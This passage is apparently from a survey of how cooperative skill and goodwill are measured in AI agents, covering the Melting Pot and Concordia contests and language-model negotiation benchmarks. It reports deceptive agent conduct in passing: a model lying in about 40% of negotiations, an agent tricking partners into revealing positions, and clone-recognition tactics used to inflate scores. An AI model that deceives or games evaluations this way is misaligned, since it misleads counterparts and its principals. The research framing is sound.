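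They also found that agents trained to maximise the group's reward often coped less well with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own. This matters for the distinction between goodwill and skill, because rewarding an agent for the group's success is about the most direct way to train it to care about others. Such agents may cope less well because they never have to learn to protect themselves. They may also settle into a division of labour that strangers do not follow.

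### The Melting Pot contest

A contest in 2023 used four of these worlds. Its organisers, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, had an earlier definition based on Legg and Hutter's, in which a cooperatively intelligent agent achieves its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare". This comes closer to including disposition than the Concordia definition does. Their score, however, is simply

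CI = Σ *P*(*S*) *R*(*S*)

where *R*(*S*) is the average reward of the tested agents in scenario *S* and *P*(*S*) is the weight of that scenario. The partners' rewards do not enter the formula. Trivedi and colleagues chose scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare, but that does not rule out achieving them at the partners' expense. Leibo and colleagues had suggested recording the partners' rewards as a secondary measure, which would reveal whether the tested agents were harming them.

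Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation, which had 51 scenarios with partners the teams had not seen. Eight teams beat the best existing baseline. The winner used hand-written rules tailored to each world, which was possible because the teams already knew the worlds.

### The Concordia Contest

Smith and colleagues applied this approach to language models in a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. The contest ran on Concordia, a text-based simulation platform where agents describe their intended actions in ordinary language. A program called the game master determines what happens and sends the agents their observations. Before the contest began, the organisers labelled each of its five settings with the abilities they expected it to require.

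| Setting | What the players do | Labelled demands |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Talk, then choose moves in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| Pub coordination | Try to meet friends who prefer different pubs, some of which may be closed | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
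| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labour action | Strike for higher pay or keep earning wages | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages and keep their own villagers on side | Negotiation, persuasion |

A total of 197 people took part, and 25 teams submitted final agents. All the agents ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that teams with bigger budgets could not win by using a better one. The teams wrote only the scaffolding, the code that manages an agent's memory, prepares what the model reads and can do calculations for it. The final evaluation used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen, with changes to the time, place, partners and number of players.

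The average score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario. Results varied a lot between scenarios, and the average in one was close to 0.9. A perfect score may be impossible with a stubborn partner, so the agents did not necessarily miss more than half of the gains available to them.

The comparison with a baseline called the "rational agent" is more informative. Only five entries did significantly better than the baseline, and most of the others did about as well or significantly worse. The leading agent also had a higher Elo rating, the rating system used in chess, with 1588 points to the baseline's 1477. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the leader would beat the baseline about 65% of the time.

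Five of the best entries and the baseline then played one another in a final round. MegaMind, the leader in the main evaluation, had the lowest Elo rating of the six, although three other ranking methods put it fourth. The winner, taehun_cgcal, had placed between second and 13th in the main evaluation, depending on the ranking method. Its designer wanted it to find common ground between the other agents "while not forgetting personal expected profit", much like the skilled but selfish buyer in the supply deal. MegaMind chose whichever of its expert personalities was best suited to countering its opponents. Six agents are too few to show which design is better, but the ranking did change with the partners.

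Two teams tried to take advantage of the copies of their own agent in resident tests. Secret AIgent had a mechanism for recognising and cooperating with its clones, and Sherlock changed its strategy depending on whether it had found other Sherlock agents. Neither ranked above the baseline by Elo. A better version of this approach could raise an agent's resident scores without making it better with strangers, which is a good reason to report resident and visitor results separately.

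Smith and colleagues estimated each labelled demand's effect on scores. Persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Discouraging antisocial behaviour means recognising uncooperative acts and punishing them appropriately. The organisers take these drops as a sign that the contest tests the abilities it was meant to.

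But the labels overlap too much to say which ability was lacking. Every setting except haggling requires persuasion, so its apparent effect may only mean that haggling was easier. Coordination, hidden information and social networks appear only in the pub setting. The statistical model allows for correlations between labels, but five settings are too few to separate the effects of eight labels.

### Inferring abilities from scores

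Both contests also used a statistical method called Measurement Layouts. The evaluator labels each task with its demands, then uses the agent's scores to infer the abilities most likely to have produced them. These abilities can then help predict the agent's scores on new tasks. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the Melting Pot entries, using seven demands, including reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions.

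In their model, *θⱼ* is the probability that an agent can meet demand *j*, and *ρ* is its base chance, which applies when a demand is absent. If *δᵢⱼ* is 1 when scenario *i* has demand *j* and 0 when it does not, the agent's expected score in that scenario is

*Λᵢ* = Π [(1 − *δᵢⱼ*)*ρ* + *δᵢⱼθⱼ*]

The product runs over all seven demands, so being good at one cannot make up for being bad at another.

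Tešić and colleagues found that some low-scoring entries had stronger inferred abilities than some high-scoring ones, particularly in reciprocity and following conventions. The high scorers had higher base chances, meaning they did better when the labelled demands were absent. The researchers suggest that the leading entries may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation helped little. The winner's hand-written rules fit this explanation.

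However, an agent with a stronger inferred ability does not necessarily score higher when that ability is needed. Suppose agent A has a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.6, while agent B has 0.9 and 0.75. Without any of the seven demands, their expected scores are 0.95⁷ and 0.9⁷, or about 0.70 and 0.48. When reciprocity is the only demand, A scores 0.95⁶ × 0.6 and B scores 0.9⁶ × 0.75, or about 0.44 and 0.40. A does better in both cases, although B has the stronger inferred ability. This is possible because inferred ability measures how well an agent keeps up its usual performance when the demand appears, and A's usual performance is high enough that it stays ahead despite the larger drop.

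Time pressure, choice of partner and ostracism were demands in exactly the same Melting Pot scenarios, so Tešić and colleagues kept only time pressure. The ability they inferred and labelled as coping with time pressure could therefore equally be an ability to choose good partners. The analysis also kept only demands associated with lower scores and covered only the entries whose scores the method could predict reasonably well.

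Smith and colleagues found that, in Concordia, persuasion was the main ability separating the best agents from the baseline, and that the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. These conclusions depend on the same overlapping labels. The labels, settings and roles helped predict most agents' scores, but a standard machine-learning method that infers no abilities predicted them better.

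### Does a high score show goodwill or skill?

The contest's publicity mixed cooperative intelligence with prosocial disposition from the start. CBMM's *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement from a research centre at MIT, invited entrants to build "the next generation of prosocial agents". The contest paper's formal protocol counts the share of agents in a scenario that play jointly cooperative strategies, but its appendix says that scores were based on individual returns, with a language model assigning points for the outcomes. The two measures can differ sharply when a partner refuses to cooperate.

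For example, suppose five players play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, each facing every other player once. The table gives the total payoff of each copy of the tested agent. The conditional agent can tell whether its partner will cooperate, and makes the same choice.

| Tested agent | Resident, one cooperator | Resident, one defector | Visitor, four cooperators | Visitor, four defectors |
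|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 12 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Always defects | 8 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Conditional | 12 | 10 | 12 | 4 |

If the score is the agent's own payoff, tests with uncooperative partners do reveal naive goodwill, but mainly in the visitor test, where the unconditional cooperator gets 0 and the conditional agent gets 4. In the resident test, the unconditional cooperator also benefits from playing with its copies, so it gets 9 and the conditional agent gets 10.

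Testing agents with uncooperative partners does not correct the problem if the score is the share of players who cooperate. With four defectors, an unconditional cooperator yields a share of one in five, while a conditional agent also defects and yields a share of zero. If the score counts only joint cooperation, the two agents tie. Neither score penalizes the unconditional cooperator for being exploited.

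Scoring by payoff has its own weakness, because it can reward an agent for exploiting trusting partners. The constant defector gets 20 points from four such partners, which raises its average over the four tests to 9, above the unconditional cooperator's 8.25. If those partners cooperated only with cooperators, it would get 4 points from them. Smith and colleagues' partners included conditional cooperators, but also naive altruists and stubborn players. They designed the settings so that selfish moves would usually lower an agent's own returns, but they acknowledge that the test scenarios contained many opportunities for exploitation.

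Uncooperative partners appeared in only some of the evaluation scenarios, so even with payoff scoring they can only partly correct the average. Separate results for each kind of partner would be much more useful. In the example, playing with four trusting partners shows an agent's disposition, because a selfish agent that understands the game would defect. Playing with four defectors shows how easily the agent can be exploited, and an average over all the tests hides both results.

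Smith and colleagues also had a language model rate the agents on traits such as fairness and empathy, and agents with higher ratings tended to earn higher returns. Goodwill may have helped the agents succeed, but the scoring may also have favoured agents that seemed kind, or the model may have rated agents higher because they were succeeding.

Some of the failures had little to do with cooperation. Agents lost track of their goals or said one thing and did another, and the model sometimes produced no meaningful output. Several participants reported much higher scores in the development scenarios than in the final ones, which suggests overfitting. In a survey, higher-ranked teams tended to rate their programming skill higher, but not their knowledge of game theory.

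Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so the contest is better evidence for a testing method than for what agents can do in 2026. The scenarios and the agents' code are public, so researchers can run them again with stronger models. But a stronger model might score higher just because it can keep track of the simulation or because it saw the published scenarios in training.

### When fair agents disagree

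The Concordia protocol sorts strategies into cooperative and uncooperative ones, which works best when everyone agrees on what counts as cooperation. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies games where reasonable players might disagree about that. These games, which the paper calls bargaining problems, have several Pareto-optimal equilibria, and the players have conflicting preferences over them.

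In their simplest example, a version of the Battle of the Sexes, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. An agent that wants the highest total will choose Bach, for a total of 5 instead of 4. An agent that wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible will choose Stravinsky, because that player then gets 2 instead of 1. An agent that wants the highest product of the two average payoffs will prefer to let a shared coin toss decide, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average.

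All three standards are impartial, since swapping the players' places would not change how they rank the outcomes. No impartial standard would favour payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10, but impartiality doesn't settle the choice between Bach and Stravinsky. If the first player maximises the total and the second prioritises the worse-off player, they go to different concerts and both get nothing, even though neither is selfish and each would have done well with a copy of itself.

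Stastny and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents in four games. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game, each have one obvious way to cooperate, and agents that had trained separately usually still cooperated in them. The other two, a repeated version of the concert game and a modified coin game, are bargaining problems. In these, separately trained agents did slightly worse if they shared a standard of fairness and much worse if they did not.

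In the modified coin game, players can collect some coins only together, and these benefit one player more than the other. Each player can also collect certain coins alone. Always collecting together gives the highest total, but an agent that dislikes inequality will want the disadvantaged player to sometimes take a coin alone. A score of 1 means the outcome was the best possible by at least one of these two standards. When both agents maximised the total, they scored 0.82. When one maximised the total and the other also cared about equality, they scored 0.12 with one assignment of roles and 0.92 with the roles swapped.

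The difference probably comes from punishment. The agents in this experiment used a form of tit-for-tat, following a cooperative plan and punishing partners who departed from it. If the disadvantaged player takes a coin to even things out, a partner that maximises the total may treat this as defection and retaliate. A disadvantaged player that maximises the total doesn't take the extra coins, so its partner has no defection to punish.

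As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a norm-adaptive agent, which can act on different standards in different circumstances. It has a list of acceptable standards and starts with one of them. If its partner departs from the plan, the agent first checks whether the partner is following another standard on the list. If so, it picks from the list again, at random in the simplest version. It punishes only when it detects real defection. In the pairing that scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.91 when the agent that maximised the total was made norm-adaptive, and to 0.69 when the other agent was. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common.

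However, flexibility makes an agent exploitable. If both players of the concert game accept either standard and end up at each concert half the time, they average 3 and 1.5, not counting the rounds they lose while settling on a standard. If the second player insists on Stravinsky, a flexible first player gives in and both get 2, so the second player gains by being stubborn. If the first player instead insists on Bach and the second gives in, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both insist, both get nothing, like the two drivers who each wait for the other to swerve.

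Better design cannot remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose the first player follows a Bach strategy and the second a Stravinsky strategy, and each strategy forms an equilibrium with a partner that shares its standard. The first player can then earn no more than 2 against the second, because otherwise it would gain by abandoning the Stravinsky arrangement, which would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second player can earn no more than 1. Agents that do better than this with partners who disagree must therefore be open to exploitation, and Stastny and colleagues note that this holds even if the agents can communicate.

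Their agents also had two advantages that most negotiators lack. They knew their partner's payoffs, and the researchers had given them the list of standards the partner might be following.

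## Negotiations with measurable joint gains

Negotiation over several issues is the most direct test of whether an agent can find mutual gains, because the experimenter assigns both sides' payoffs and can list the possible deals and work out the best one. The final deal has a known value to each side, so the experimenter doesn't have to label any move as cooperative. In most negotiation experiments each agent sees only its own payoffs, but Stastny and colleagues told their agents what the partner wanted. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), agents make binding offers separately from their chat messages, so a program can compute the payoffs without a judge interpreting the conversation.

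### Creating value and claiming it

Suppose agents A and B negotiate over two issues that they can divide in any proportion. A values the first issue at 8 points and the second at 2, while B values them at 2 and 8. Without a deal, both get nothing. The Nash product in the table is A's gain over no deal multiplied by B's, so it is high only if both do well.

| Deal | A's points | B's points | Sum | Nash product | Share of the best sum |
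|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues equally | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 62.5% |
| Each takes the issue it values more | 8 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 100% |
| A gives B everything | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 62.5% |

Trading the issues yields 6 more points in total than splitting each one equally. Negotiators call this logrolling, which *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) defines as trading concessions on issues one values less for gains on issues one values more. Generosity alone leaves the total at 10, because if A gives B its half of both issues, A loses 5 points and B gains 5. Compared with the trade, A loses 8 points and B gains 2, so an agent would deliberately choose this only if it cared more than four times as much about B's payoff as about its own.

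Negotiators create value by raising their combined total, and claim value by getting more of that total for themselves. Most real negotiations involve both, as does Deal or No Deal, a widely used test in which two agents divide books, hats and balls. In one case from *Iterative Policy Optimization*, there are three books, one hat and two balls. One agent values each book and each ball at 2 points and the hat at nothing. Its partner values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. They create value by giving the books to the first agent and the hat to its partner, for 6 points each. The balls are worth the same to both, so dividing them differently only moves points from one agent to the other. With one ball each, they both finish with 8 points.

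When a buyer and seller negotiate only over price, as in the fruit haggling in the Concordia contest, every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar less for the seller. They create value by reaching a deal, and the price only determines how they divide it.

### What the measures respond to

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, give formal definitions for a benchmark adapted from business-school negotiation exercises. Let *uᵢ* be a party's payoff from a deal and *bᵢ* what it could get without one. Its surplus is *sᵢ* = *uᵢ* − *bᵢ*, and for two parties

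*P* = *s₁* + *s₂*, efficiency = *P*/*P\**, and party *i*'s share = *sᵢ*/*P*

where *P\** is the largest total surplus any deal could produce.

Efficiency mostly reflects the two agents' joint skill. In the two-issue example, selfish agents have as much reason as caring ones to look for the trade. Goodwill can help if it makes the agents more willing to reveal what they want. An efficiency score also needs a baseline, since the equal split captures 62.5% of the surplus even if neither agent looks for a trade.

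Agreement rates rise with negotiating skill, but also with willingness to concede, and an agent that accepts any offer will agree every time. A good test therefore includes cases where no deal would benefit both sides. Zhu and colleagues used such a test to screen models for their benchmark and excluded those that did not reliably walk away.

Some researchers measure how far a deal is from the Pareto frontier. In the example, the frontier consists of two straight lines, one from (10, 0) to (8, 8) and the other from (8, 8) to (0, 10). The equal split is about 3.6 points below the frontier, while the deal in which A gives everything away is on it. A test that scored deals only on whether they were Pareto-optimal would therefore give the giveaway full marks, even though it scores poorly on both the sum and the Nash product.

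The division of the surplus is the measure most sensitive to disposition, but an agent with a small share may have been generous or just bargained badly. An agent can also increase its share while getting fewer points. If A takes the whole second issue and half of the first, it gets 6 points and B gets 1. A's share rises to 86%, from 50% in the trade, but A has 2 points fewer. Zhu and colleagues use these shares to rank models against one another, so their ranking measures how much of the surplus each model claims.

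### How close models come to the best deal

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a teaching exercise in which six parties negotiate over a project such as an airport. They have five issues to settle, with 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. A deal passes if at least five parties accept it, including the project's proposer and its funder. Only 55 of the possible deals (7.6%) would pass, and only 12 would satisfy all six parties.

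After 24 turns, the proposer's final deal passed in 81% of GPT-4's games and satisfied all six parties in 33%. These results come from the best of six prompts; the other five had pass rates between 15% and 60%. When the researchers removed the step in which agents infer what the others want, the pass rate fell to 60%, although with 20 games per prompt, some of that drop may be due to chance. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that a later reproduction of this work also raised doubts about comparing studies, because results can depend on the model and set-up.

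Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic LLM*, supplied the missing reasoning as a fixed workflow. The agent starts by treating every possible set of partner values as equally likely. It then proposes the deal that is best for itself among those that might be envy-free, meaning that neither side would prefer the other's items. If the partner refuses, the agent revises its estimate of the partner's values and proposes again.

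Hua and colleagues tested the workflow on 44 difficult cases of Deal or No Deal, in which the two sides value the items similarly and so have little to gain from trade. All the items together are worth 10 points to each agent, and the best deals gave the pair 12.48 points on average. The table compares pairs without and with the workflow. The last column shows the average total divided by the agreement rate, assuming failed negotiations score zero.

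| Model | Agreement | Pareto-optimal deals | Average total | Total per agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% → 100% | 36% → 91% | 5.70 → 12.31 | 11.9 → 12.3 |
| GPT-4o | 64% → 100% | 41% → 86% | 7.14 → 12.18 | 11.2 → 12.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% → 100% | 70% → 80% | 11.11 → 12.11 | 11.6 → 12.1 |

Opus and GPT-4o improved with the workflow mostly because they stopped ending negotiations without a deal. The deals they reached without the workflow were fairly good, though they may have agreed mainly in the easier cases. GPT-4o's negotiations also fell from 18 rounds to 5, which suggests its agents had been repeating themselves without making progress.

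Zhu and colleagues tested newer models on negotiating a job offer with several terms, pairing each model with a copy of itself. They also tested the models with scaffolding that tracks the negotiation, infers the partner's preferences and plans each round. For comparison, 23 pairs of students finishing a negotiation course captured 87.4% of the available surplus on average.

| Model | Efficiency unaided | Efficiency with scaffolding |
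|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

GPT-5 did significantly better than the students and Claude Opus 4.5 did significantly worse, but no model did significantly worse than the students when given scaffolding. The models that gained most from scaffolding had presumably been skipping steps they could carry out. All of these models now have successors. Pairs of copies of the same model may also have succeeded partly because they share habits.

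Good joint results did not require honesty. Gemini 3 Pro also created significantly more value than the students, but its lie rate was about 40% on the benchmark's measure of deception. An evaluator who took high efficiency as a sign of goodwill would miss the deception.

Results are much weaker in *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which covers 160 buying and selling tasks. A Claude model came within 5% of the frontier in 21.2% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. Each reached a deal that was both efficient and fair in only about 8% of cases. A deal counts as fair if its Nash product is at least 0.20 when the maximum surplus is 1, so on the frontier any split up to about 72 to 28 qualifies. Claude reached efficient deals more often, but only about two fifths of them were fair, compared with more than half of GPT-5.4's.

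The difference from PieArena is partly due to scoring. A pair that always captured 90% of the surplus would score well on average efficiency but never come within 5% of the frontier. The task also matters. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), several of the contracts that models negotiated were on or close to the exact frontier when nothing in the environment was random.

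### Using what one knows about a partner

An obvious explanation for missed gains is that agents fail to understand their partner. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested this explanation with a car sale that had ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. The buyer, the seller, both or neither received a ranked summary of their partner's priorities, with 100 negotiations in each condition. The study mainly used Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

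In their written reasoning, the agents identified their partners' priorities early and accurately, but this did not reliably help the informed side. When only the seller had the information, the buyer did much better than before and the seller did worse.

To see why, Cosentino and colleagues compared each agent's successive offers using two measures:

*c* = Σ max(0, *dᵢ*Δ*ᵢ*) and *g* = (1/*K*) Σ sign(*θₖ*)Δ*ₖ*

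Δ is the change in a term from one offer to the next, and *dᵢ* is +1 or −1 depending on which direction the agent thinks the partner prefers. The agent's own weights are *θₖ*, and *K* is the number of its top priorities. So *c* measures how far the agent moves towards its partner, *g* measures how much it gains on what it cares about most, and a skilled trader raises both at once.

In the two-issue example, suppose A first proposes splitting both issues evenly, then offers B all of the second issue, which matters more to B than to A, and asks for nothing in return. The payoffs go from 5 and 5 to 4 and 9. The concession creates value, since the sum rises by 3, but the gain is not mutual because A is worse off. If A also asks for the whole first issue in the same offer, each side gets 8.

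The agents in the car sale often made one-sided concessions. This fits the overall results, in which informing both sides raised the sum of their normalised payoffs by less than 5%, from 1.096 to 1.148, while the seller's payoff fell. The final deals depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on what the agents valued.

Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. The agents could state a trade but could not build a series of offers around it. GPT-4 similarly failed to act on what it knew in the Battle of the Sexes game.

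Goodwill could explain some of the concessions, but sellers were more accommodating than buyers, and a general concern for the partner should appear in both roles. The sellers may have learned from their training data to please customers. The two roles also have different ranges and payoffs, which makes their concessions harder to compare.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) offers a way to locate such failures. In it, 13 models negotiate a price with a scripted partner whose limits and strategy the evaluator knows. Each model plays the same case under three conditions: seeing only the partner's offers and messages, knowing the correct probabilities for the partner's hidden traits, and knowing the traits themselves. If a model does worse than the best strategy even when it knows the traits, the remaining gap comes from how it acts on the information, which could reflect poor bargaining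 or a reluctance to press the partner.

The frontier models in TERMS-Bench closed nearly all the feasible deals but captured different shares of the surplus. Since a price only divides the surplus, whatever an agent failed to capture in a completed deal went to its partner. A small share might disappoint an agent's principal, but a pair that closes nearly every feasible deal secures most of the available joint gain.

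### Warm and dominant negotiators

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied how an agent's manner affects negotiations. They invited 253 people to write prompts for a negotiating agent and had every agent negotiate with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations. The scenarios were the sale of a chair, and a tenancy and a job offer that each involved several issues. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the prompts were the main difference between them. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and competitiveness).

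In the scenarios with several issues, warmer agents created more value and earned more points for themselves because they reached more deals. Among completed deals, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones and did not create significantly more value. Dominant agents earned more points per deal but created less value with their partners.

Comparing only completed deals may understate how well the warm agents negotiated. If they closed some difficult negotiations that colder agents would have failed to close, those deals could lower their average even if warmth did not worsen their terms. The competition also did not assign warmth at random, and people who wrote warm prompts may have included other useful instructions.

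The study's results show that a friendly manner can prevent a breakdown without helping the agents find a better trade. This is not evidence that prosocial agents negotiate better, because warmth here is a style of negotiating that even a purely selfish agent would have reason to adopt if it led to more deals.

The prompt with the best combined results told the agent to prepare before negotiating by ranking its goals, valuing each item, setting a limit, considering what the other side might want and choosing a strategy. This agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed. The agent that ranked highest for value claimed tricked other agents into revealing their positions, and its partners rated it among the worst.

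### Efficient agents that others can exploit

Hua and colleagues also ran negotiations in which only one side used their workflow, and the other side earned more in all six comparisons. They attribute this to the workflow, which led one side to consider fairness when the other did not.

An agent can benefit from adopting the workflow even when its partner earns more. When the opening player in a pair of Opus agents adopted it, that player's average rose from 2.68 to 5.09, still less than its partner's 5.53. In four of the six comparisons, the agent that adopted the workflow scored higher than it did without it. Sonnet's opening player was one of the exceptions, as its average fell from 5.55 to 4.88 while its partner's rose from 5.57 to 6.57.

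*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced a test of both joint welfare and exploitability. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and fight over territories called supply centres, and only one can win. In the paper's version, players instead try to collect as many points as possible before the game ends. Each year, they receive one point for every supply centre they hold beyond the number of military units they keep. Everyone can therefore gain by disarming, but a disarmed player is easy to invade.

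The paper proves that, in a simplified version of the game, players can disarm together in equilibrium and all do better if they disarm earlier. If they wait until the final year, nobody has time to rearm and attack, but they collect points only once. Disarming earlier requires more cooperative capability, because the other players must be able to jointly punish a player that rearms.

The researchers measured joint welfare with the Nash product, extended to seven players and with no deal counted as zero:

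*W* = (*u₁* × *u₂* × … × *u₇*)^(1/7)

The score is zero if any player ends up with nothing, however well the others do. GPT-4 scored highest of the six models when all seven players were copies of the same model, and several models did no better than a player that chose moves at random.

To measure exploitability, Mukobi and colleagues replaced one or two players with exploiters. Each exploiter played like GPT-4 until the others had disarmed or three years had passed, then switched to a program trained for conquest, and later disarmed again to collect points. Even a single exploiter could profit. Mukobi and colleagues describe the other agents as "extremely dovish and credulous" because they kept attributing peaceful motives to a player that was invading them.

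Games against exploiters showed that GPT-4's cooperation depended on having peaceful partners. An evaluator who saw only the games between copies would have attributed it to skill. The agents misread what the invader was doing, so goodwill is not a good explanation for the failure. The models are from 2023, and the researchers ran only one game for each set of exploiters, so the result matters now mainly for its method. Most of the later benchmarks above report how well pairs do but don't measure how much a determined exploiter could take from them.

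### Do models follow the payoffs they are given?

Assigned payoffs let the experimenter calculate what each deal is worth, but they determine an agent's motives only if the agent tries to maximise its own payoff, and sometimes the prompt asks for something else. In the main version of their game, Abdelnabi and colleagues wanted agents to give their own score no more weight than anyone else's. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) reproduces a cooperative prompt that tells agents to empathise with the other parties and accommodate their preferences. GPT-4's 81% therefore measures how well it finds a compromise when told to look for one.

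GPT-4 followed different motives when the prompt spelled them out. A greedy agent proposed deals that were better for itself, and the group's success rate fell to 57%, or to 27% when the greedy agent was the proposer. GPT-4 also supported or opposed environmental protection according to the scores it was given, which suggests that its own leanings did not override those scores. GPT-3.5 failed to turn the same instructions into suitable proposals.

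More recent models can still act against their own payoffs. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept a price that would have left it worse off than no deal, although it knew its own value or cost. In one negotiation between two copies, which included a suggestion to "find a fair middle ground", a safeguard blocked the trade and both got nothing. A seller that accepts a price below its cost may be knowingly generous, or it may be splitting the difference between two offers without checking that the midpoint covers its cost. These conversations are illustrative, so they do not show how often this happens.

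This and the accommodating sellers in the car negotiation are some evidence of a drift towards agreeableness. The strength of the drift probably varies with the prompt. Hua and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus made different choices in simple games when they changed one adjective in its instructions, such as "witty" to "compassionate", and kept the payoffs the same.

This drift complicates comparisons of skill. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) keeps the prompt fixed in supply-chain bargaining and compares model tiers by measures such as the share of the maximum surplus they realise. If one tier were more inclined to accept whatever the partner offered, part of any difference between tiers would reflect how the models treated their objective rather than their skill.

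A short test before the negotiation could separate the two. The evaluator would show agent A both sides' payoffs in the two-issue example and let it impose one of four deals: 10 and 0, 8 and 8, 5 and 5, or 0 and 10. An agent that adds *w* times B's payoff to its own should take everything if *w* is below one quarter, choose the 8 and 8 trade if *w* is between one quarter and four, and give everything away if *w* is above four. No weight makes 5 and 5 the best choice. An agent told to maximise its own points should choose 10 and 0. If it chooses the trade, it is giving B's payoff some weight without being told to. If an agent passes over 5 and 5 here but settles for it in the actual negotiation, it recognised a better deal when choosing alone but failed to reach it with a partner.

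## Experiments with contracts, mediators and reputation

In most of the negotiations above, a deal took effect as soon as both sides accepted it. But when agents make promises and then act separately, each has to consider whether the other will keep its word. Game theory offers several ways to get agents to keep their promises. If capable agents can use them, they may reach mutual gains without any goodwill.

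### Four ways to make cooperation pay

In *CoopEval*, Emanuel Tewolde, Xiao Zhang and colleagues compare four cooperation mechanisms, which change the rules of a game so that selfish players can do well by cooperating. Non-binding talk does not count as a mechanism, because defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma still scores higher whatever the players say beforehand. In their version, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2.

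Suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. They expect to play five rounds but never know which will be the last. One player cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for good. If the partner always cooperates, it expects 2 points a round, for a total of 10. If it defects from the start, it gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the four further rounds expected, for a total of 7. With these payoffs, a selfish agent does best to cooperate against this player as long as the chance of another round is at least one half.

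In experiments with reputation, an agent meets a new partner each round, who sees a record of the agent's earlier games. The agent's payoffs are the same as in repeated games with one partner if new partners punish a defection as that partner would have. However, they must be able to tell whether the agent defected unprovoked or to punish an earlier defection, so they also need to know how the agent's former partners had behaved.

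Mediation lets an agent delegate its move to a third party whose plan is public. A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, an agent gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself. If the partner does not delegate, delegating has the same result as defecting. A selfish agent therefore never does worse by delegating than by playing for itself.

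A contract changes the payoffs, as in the first section's example. If each player must give 2 points to a partner who cooperates, then whatever the partner does, cooperating yields 2 points and defecting yields 1.

The researchers prove that if all players prefer some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, they can reach that outcome in equilibrium under any of the four mechanisms. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of further rounds, and reputation requires full records. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so agents still need the skill to find the better equilibrium.

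### How well models used the mechanisms

The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own points and tested every combination of models. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents played a three-player public goods game, a Traveller's Dilemma with claims from 2 to 5, and a trust game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. To choose a mediator or contract, each agent proposed one and the agents voted. Each agent then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

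In the table, 0 means the agents did no better than if everyone had defected, and 100 means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated. The figures for individual games are the paper's average payoffs converted to this scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Reputation, longer record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 22.7 |
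| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32.1 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 58.7 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 69.5 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80.1 |

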